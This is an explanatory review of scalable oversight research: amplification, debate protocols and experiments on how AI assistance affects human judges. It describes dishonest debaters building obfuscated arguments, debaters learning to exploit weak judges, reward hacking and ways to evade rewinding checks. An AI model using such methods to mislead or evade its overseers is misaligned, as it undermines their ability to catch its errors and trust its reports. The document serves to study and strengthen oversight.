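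It may also be better to collect fewer, more careful judgments. In 100 hours, an overseer can make 6,000 one-minute judgments or 50 two-hour ones. Shlegeris suggested that larger models might learn enough from each example to make the 50 a better choice. He also distinguished throughput, the number of judgments an overseer can make, from latency, how long each one takes to arrive. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but an agent that needs permission to run a risky command still has to wait for one of them to finish.

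Later work on debate has moved in the same direction. The original theory allowed the agents unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) analyzes debates in which the honest agent's strategy has to run within a time limit. Where such a debate is possible, the agent arguing for the correct answer can still expect to do better than an opponent with no limit. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, one of the paper's authors agreed with the quantitative view and said the paper covers "the purest quantitative situation for debate".

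## What do amplification and debate still require of people?

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate all reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to split questions sensibly or recognize who won an argument. How hard this is depends partly on how much of the problem that person is shown.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

William Saunders, the first author of *Trial without Error*, pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that Christiano's writing on amplification could describe two very different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task. They can read as much as time allows, delegate parts of the task and look at the results. Their main duty is to try to be helpful.

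A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a finite set, whether those inputs are the original question or helpers' answers. They can pass anything else to another copy of themselves without looking at it. "Bandwidth" here means the size of the set of inputs an overseer may see, not how much they can process in a given time.

The suggested sizes come from Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification*. He felt "pretty safe" with about 10^8 possible inputs and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10^30, and wasn't sure about sizes in between. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could see at each size.

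| What the overseer sees | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 | 24 |

These figures count every combination of words, letters or pixels, including nonsense. A list of the 100 million most common questions would leave out the nonsense, so it could include longer questions, such as "When did the Great Depression begin?", but it would have no room for a contract or a photograph.

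### Why anyone would restrict the overseer this much

Christiano worried about attacks, meaning inputs that make a well-meaning person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that convinces an overseer to sabotage the project. If one copy of a person misbehaves on one day in a million, the other copies can outvote it, but an argument that convinces one copy will convince them all.

Amplification is more likely to encounter such inputs because it uses so many copies. If one task in a million contains an attack, a million independent tasks have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Saunders noted that a corrupted copy could then spread the attack to others.

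People can test a small set of inputs in advance. Christiano estimated that someone who made up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. If they looked for dangerous questions instead of random ones, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, so they could feasibly check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Checking the equivalent of 10^30 would take about five trillion years, even with a billion people working a thousand times as efficiently.

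The method also needs questions to get simpler as people split them. Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person inventing questions at random would come up with Q. Half of the time, this person invents a larger question and picks one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. A small question is therefore simple if many larger ones lead to it. "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16, a part is simpler than the whole as long as nobody who sees the part could guess the whole with more than a 1 in 32 chance.

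The set of inputs is finite, so the overseer could answer each input once, and a lookup table of the answers could then replace the overseer. At 30 seconds per answer, 400 people could give 100 million answers in about a year. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

Because a lookup table supplies the answers, this version of amplification needs much less of people's attention and presence than watching a system at work. But the table's answers are fixed, so information about what users want now has to come from outside it. People also have to do the hardest thinking beforehand, when they work out how to reason in such small steps.

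### What the narrow view loses

A high-bandwidth overseer can use common sense, so given a good summary of a decision, they may choose well without a theory of how to choose. But it is unclear how far people can divide up difficult work. Saunders asked whether someone could solve a math textbook problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and also have only 15 minutes each.

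Some ways of dividing a task are dangerous. To decide what the user wants the system to do, an overseer might ask, "What are the user's values?" and then, "What action is best according to these values?" Each question sounds reasonable, but by answering them in turn the system optimizes an approximate model of the user's values, which continual feedback was meant to avoid. So the overseer needs to understand AI safety as well as the task.

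Wei Dai raised the problem of knowledge that people can use but not explain. For example, a translator who has learned French from many examples may know how a sentence should sound without knowing any rule for it. If each copy of the translator sees only a word or two, none of them can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting of the task the system might not know French at all. It would then have to learn to safely use outside sources such as dictionaries and human translators.

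Saunders reports the objection that an amplified low-bandwidth overseer would not end up reasoning like a human. Saunders thought it was then wrong to call the method learning to reason from humans, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. Christiano partly agreed, writing that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from them.

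Saunders quotes Christiano's reply for image classification, a game much like the cat-and-dog debates. One debater says that a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this by saying that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge looks at. Amplification could follow the same claims upward, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily.

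This suggests that a group can recognize a cat even if none of its members sees the picture. It doesn't show that the group would see as people do, and Saunders noted that the process looks very different from human vision. The task is also easy to split, because people can settle any dispute by checking the pixels. It is harder to split the task of recognizing that a friend who says "I'm fine" means the opposite, because the listener may hear it in the tone and can't confirm it by checking any single word.

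Saunders became more nervous about amplification but still saw uses for high-bandwidth oversight. Researchers might find another defense against attacks, or use high-bandwidth oversight temporarily for limited tasks while they develop something better.

### What debate needs from its judges

A debate judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't have to think of them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote that a good judge would check whether the arguments are consistent with each other and with facts the judge can verify, and would be willing to change their mind when a debater points out a bias.

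Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the strengths and weaknesses of its judges. If a judge accepts misleading evidence for what they already believe, a debater's best strategy is to supply it. Debate might therefore work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell didn't know whether people are above this threshold, and warned that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

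Teams of judges could also have a threshold for individual accuracy. If 101 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time when each judge is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time when each is right 45% of the time.

The judge also needs something to check. If two debaters see the result of a coin flip and the judge doesn't, the judge can't tell from their arguments whether it came up heads.

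In an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't correct this easy mistake because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. This probably improves verdicts, but the judge has to be present during the debate, whereas someone who only reads transcripts can work at any time.

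Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", as earlier research had identified unusually good forecasters. Experimenters can measure judging skill only on questions whose answers they already know. To rely on superjudges for other questions, they would need evidence that the skill carries over between subjects.

A good judge may have to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge has to inspect. In their simplest method, one debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, where each step combines two earlier values. The other debater points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its result and the two values it combines. For a calculation with about a billion steps, the judge reads only 33 bits. But their proofs assume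 all-powerful debaters, who can always find a wrong step if there is one.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) found this when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several other problems by changing the rules. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

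Researchers studying debate found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built to be hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X.

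The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Anyone who could reliably identify a false claim at this step and every later one could factor the number. If the debate continues with a true claim, the dishonest debater defends it and wins.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where they had a general method for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After ten such steps in support of a wrong answer, the chance that all ten claims are true is only about 1 in 1,000. The debater has probably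 assumed several falsehoods without knowing which claims are false, so studying the debater's reasoning wouldn't reveal them.

Random checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge has to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that by then the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human check every step.

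The judge can't reject every long argument, because correct arguments can be long too. A dishonest debater can say that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater can about a wrong one. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to hold and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, they should be only 0.004% sure of the conclusion. In the physics debates, judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a simple claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

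Part of the difficulty is again that people can't spell out everything they know. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The same may be true of an AI system. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that a person can judge may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the version that an AI can judge is short.

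Barnes and Christiano believed the problem also affects amplification, because it relies on small steps that add up to a large argument. They concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that stay correct unless many steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to stop asking the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true:

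1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of answers to the smaller claims is. Alice earns points if these estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
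4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, a person judges whether a simple claim is true, and the rules compare this verdict with Bob's estimate.

Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses. In the last round, her reward is

a × (h − p),

where p is Bob's probability that the claim is true and h is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. Alice chooses a, which is 1 if she says p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she says it is about right.

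Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his belief that Alice's answer is wrong, so she can't accuse him of contradicting himself. If she picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average.

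If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Bob must eventually contradict himself or bring a wrong estimate to the human judge. The possible rewards grow each round, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

The theorem holds only if Alice knows the correct answer to every smaller claim that could come up and can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each smaller answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any small part of the evidence. In the published proof, Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

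Under these conditions, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. An Alice who always answers wrongly can expect almost nothing if Bob computes enough. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/256, so training may need hundreds of debates to detect the difference. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions and if training leads Bob to respond well to whatever strategy Alice adopts.

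If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one. The original 2025 version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability that affected the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

In theory, a debate judge has an easy job. In the paper's example of an ordinary debate about a large change to a program, the judge only has to check which version of a software library a company uses. In prover-estimator debate, the judge also settles just one small claim at the end, without reading the argument above it.

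The theorem treats the person's verdict as the truth, and the last round has the largest possible reward. If people consistently misjudged some kind of claim, Bob would learn to predict the mistake, and Alice could learn to build arguments that depend on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems future protocols should address.

### Newer protocols

In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states the answer to each. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round. He uses the structure of the argument to calculate the probability of picking each claim, so he doesn't need to know which of them are false.

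Suppose Alice supports a claim by saying that most published papers on a subject agree with it. If she says that two-thirds of them agree when most actually disagree, at least a quarter of the papers she lists in support must be wrong or misrepresented. If she says that 50 out of 99 agree, a single bad paper could be enough to make her majority false. The table shows how much harder it is to catch her in the second case, and in a proof where every step matters.

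| Alice's argument | Lowest chance that one random pick finds a false claim | Lowest chance after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of papers agree | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 100 steps of a proof hold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each debate ends with one human judgment. A 95% chance of catching Alice takes about 190 debates in the first case, or a little over three hours of a judge's time at one minute per judgment. In the second case, it takes about 374,000 debates and more than 6,000 hours. Bob can avoid the need for so many debates by objecting that the argument is too sensitive, but then a correct claim with only a slim majority supporting it also loses.

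Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions. To do substantially better, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

Mathematical proofs usually fail the stability requirement, since one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Prover-estimator debate would therefore be better suited to judging whether a drug works than to judging whether a bank's software contains a back door, where the answer can depend on a single line of code.

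Debate also relies on one of the two AI systems arguing for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption for calculations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgments behind it are wrong. They question a single AI system about one part of its work, restore it to an earlier saved state, and then question it about another part. The system can't adjust its answers to fit together because it doesn't remember the other questions.

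A false result would need many false judgments to support it, so a few random checks are likely to find one. In an experiment with a small image classifier as the judge, the method typically needed about 76 judgments, even for a calculation that would otherwise have needed 67 million. The method still treats the judge's answers as correct, and it fails if the AI system can store notes that rewinding doesn't erase.

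## Do assisted overseers judge better in experiments?

The proofs about debate assume that the human judge decides correctly. Experiments can measure how often people do, and whether AI help improves their judgment. So far, help has mostly made people more accurate when the AI was right, and has often made them less accurate when it was wrong. For oversight, the loss matters more than the gain, because the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

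### The first tests

In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarize books in stages. It summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, so a person could check one stage without reading the whole book. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an early success in splitting up a realistic task.

William Saunders and colleagues tested AI-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that such critiques helped people find flaws, though the critics sometimes invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

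Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a test called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more accurate on a subject than the participants but less accurate than experts. The participants answer questions with the model's help, and researchers check their answers against the experts'. People who chatted with the model did better than both unassisted people and the model alone, on exam questions and on questions about long passages.

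*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But it suggests that much of the gain came from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

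Suppose someone knows 20% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 75% of the time on any question. The rule gives

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%,

which is 5 points better than the model, although the person never caught a mistake by examining the model's argument. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, the same knowledge adds only 0.4 points.

### Debates about hidden texts

A debate experiment needs judges who know less than the debaters. Several researchers arranged this by hiding a story from the judge. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the question and their arguments.

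Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, with no opponent who could expose a misleading argument. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. In the consultancies with human advisers and judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate with stronger advisers, but more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive without retraining.

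When the text is hidden, the judge lacks information rather than skill. Someone with time to read the story could usually answer the question without a debate, so a few well-chosen quotations can supply what the judge is missing. But quoting a line of a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow it. These experiments therefore support debate for overseers who have no time to read a long report, but they are much weaker evidence that debate helps overseers who could read the whole report and still not understand it.

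Kenton and colleagues also tested debates without a hidden text, using weak AI models as judges. In these tests, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Models are convenient substitutes for human judges because they can judge thousands of debates, but the results may not carry over to people.

### Debates without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which the debaters had no secret text. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

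| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate about the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate about a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then combined votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows show statistically significant gains. The people in the second row started ten points behind those who questioned an adviser, so they had more room to improve. Even after the debate, more than four in ten of their answers were wrong.

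Combining votes helped more than discussion did. In a separate condition, groups of people discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident answers were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those that people were at least 85% confident in. But only 27.6% of answers met that threshold, so an organization would have to collect about 360 judgments to get 100 that did.

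The debates had mixed effects on model judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold false beliefs, had to agree on a verdict. Replacing people with a panel of identical models can therefore make judgments worse while using more computation.

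Nobody trained the debaters in this experiment to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weak model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. An experiment with untrained debaters can't show which effect would be larger with human judges.

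Overseers' success also depends on how much stronger the other system is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of overseers and stronger systems across four games. Debate gave the overseers the best chance of success for a given gap in skill, but their chances fell in every game as the system they oversaw became stronger.

### When a person adds accuracy to an AI rater

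Many AI raters are already more accurate than the people who might assist them. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI. One way to use people well is therefore to find the cases where they still outperform the AI.

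Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried this with fact-checking. They built an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence written by Gemini is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the usable runs agreed. They compared it with 475 people recruited online, using 1,918 sentences that trained fact-checkers had already labeled.

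The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%.

If people judge only part of the cases, the change in overall accuracy is

share of cases they judge × (their accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

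The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. This matches the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues measured. When people also had search results and quotations that the AI had selected, the combination reached 91.3%.

Some of that second gain may come from practice. Many of the assisted people had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted comparison came from the first round. In a later round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first, and combining their votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. The selected evidence no longer helped people significantly. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflated the result slightly.

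Dividing the work this way saves a lot of human time. People in the first round made 25.2 ratings an hour. At five ratings per sentence, judging all 1,918 sentences would take about 380 hours. In the round with selected evidence, they made 14.8 ratings an hour, so five ratings for each of the 280 uncertain sentences would take about 95 hours. The two speeds don't show whether the evidence slowed people down, because the later sentences were also harder.

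### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance?

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's mistakes that one would have avoided without its help. To measure it, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's research. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups.

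| What people saw | All sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's verdicts agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly canceled out. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The researchers suggested that the quotations could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

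The experiment also included a one-round debate, in which people saw a case for each verdict. The debate caused no over-reliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of the group without help. People may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides.

Neither warnings nor money stopped people from relying too much on the AI. Everyone who received its help read that it might be misleading. A further test offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly, but those who saw the AI's verdicts still over-relied on them. The early proposals often counted on a motivated overseer, but motivation doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance.

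Recchia and colleagues compared assisted people with the simple alternative of accepting every answer the model gives. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they guessed, questioned a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them all.

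Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half when the model's initial answer was wrong. Overseers need this kind of help, though the result needs repeating because the researchers hadn't planned to test for it.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it.

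The participants did slightly worse than someone who accepted every answer would have. They spent almost 1,700 hours in total if everyone used the suggested 20 minutes. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

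A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main study, but two others did worse than almost all of those participants. With only ten people, the comparison is rough. The list of points may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its items would help a non-expert.

Recchia and colleagues' result may differ from Jain and colleagues' because Recchia's participants knew the AI's answer before they looked for evidence, while the people whom quotations helped in Jain's study never saw the AI's verdict. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. An organization could test it by asking its reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

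### Harder questions and safety tasks

Fact-checking suits this division of work because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with more than 420 people and 1,886 questions, including graduate-level science, long passages and signs of deception. On the questions they used to test combining human and AI judgments, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending the uncertain cases to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

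People could add little, because they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence also didn't help much in finding those questions. On the deception tasks, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried a method that resembles iterated amplification. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones on average, people answered those on which it had low confidence, and the model combined the results. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points for long passages but did not raise it for deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model generated questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, and the other answers couldn't make up for that omission.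 In the original proposal, a person would choose the smaller questions, so this result is mostly evidence against having a model choose them.

In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks closer to real oversight, such as recognizing an agent's unsafe plan or deciding whether a model had lied. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The majority judgment of unassisted people was right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but the two often got different items right.

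| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would be right on 78.0% of the items. Different models' mistakes also resembled each other more than they resembled people's mistakes. A person can therefore help catch errors that a second model of similar accuracy would miss.

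Assistance removed much of this advantage. When people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini 3 Flash instead split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organization that measured only overall accuracy would miss these drops, because people did better on the items the models got right and their overall accuracy changed by only a couple of points.

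People also recognized fewer of the detailed unsafe plans when they had help. They recognized 89.7% without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

In one example, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unassisted people recognized this as deceptive. The three assisted people saw Sonnet's interpretation that the reply was truthful next to the correct interpretation, and two of them chose the wrong one. The researchers had hidden Sonnet's ranking and confidence, so the assisted people didn't know which interpretation it ranked higher.

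Shi and colleagues also did not find a reliable way to decide when to trust the person. Across 260 ways of combining the answers, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. Three of their methods missed the same 59% of useful human corrections in the unsafe-plan and deception tasks, compared with 3% to 4% in the other tasks. As before, a rule based on a model's confidence misses the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

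Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of people may explain part of the change. Shi's and Xu's teams both relied on people recruited online. Experts might correct more mistakes, particularly in technical subjects.

### Assisted code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested trained people on an ordinary part of their work. In the experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. Some developers worked alone, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and some started from a review that listed every planted flaw, which they believed an AI had written. Each developer could work under all three conditions on different programs.

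Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had flagged. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone but no more serious ones. They would therefore have been less likely than developers working alone to find a back door elsewhere in the program.

Even the complete list didn't save time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The 72 reviews took more than 50 hours, an average of over 40 minutes each. The programs had at most 528 lines and the AI reviews came from GPT-4, so larger programs and newer models could give different results.

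*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which AI help slowed reviewers down. A tool called MetaMateCR wrote a fix for each review comment. When reviewers could see these fixes, they spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Showing the fixes to the code's author and collapsing them for the reviewer removed the delay. The result doesn't show whether the extra checking caught any bad fixes.

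Data from everyday work also give little sign that AI help has solved the problem of speed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This suggests that adopting the tools isn't enough, but it can't show that they are useless, because people with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to use them.

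### Time, attention and presence

Most of these experiments measured accuracy much more carefully than human time. Carro and colleagues limited each debate to about 600 words, which takes two or three minutes to read, but their main results compare accuracy, not accuracy per hour. Shi and colleagues recorded how long each answer took and found that large increases in time didn't consistently improve accuracy.

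The experiments tested sustained attention even less. Jain and colleagues analyzed only the first 28 or 42 sentences each person rated, so their results don't cover the end of a long day, when approval fatigue would be worst. Their participants improved from one round to the next, which suggests that practice can help people who return to a task, but not that they would stay alert through thousands of correct answers.

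The AI in these experiments also made mistakes much more often than agents do in ordinary work. It was wrong about a quarter of the time in Recchia and colleagues' studies and about a third of the time in Shi and colleagues'.

A more realistic test would take far more labor. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, researchers would need about 100,000 judgments to observe how people handle 100 mistakes. At the speed of Jain and colleagues' first round, those judgments would take almost 4,000 hours.

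Overseers' presence is even harder to study with people hired for a few hours. Jain and colleagues had a small version of this problem in their second round. They requested 256 hours of work for each experiment over three days but received an average of 185, because each group had only about 80 active raters. They could continue with fewer ratings, but an AI agent waiting for permission to act would have had to wait longer or go ahead without an answer.
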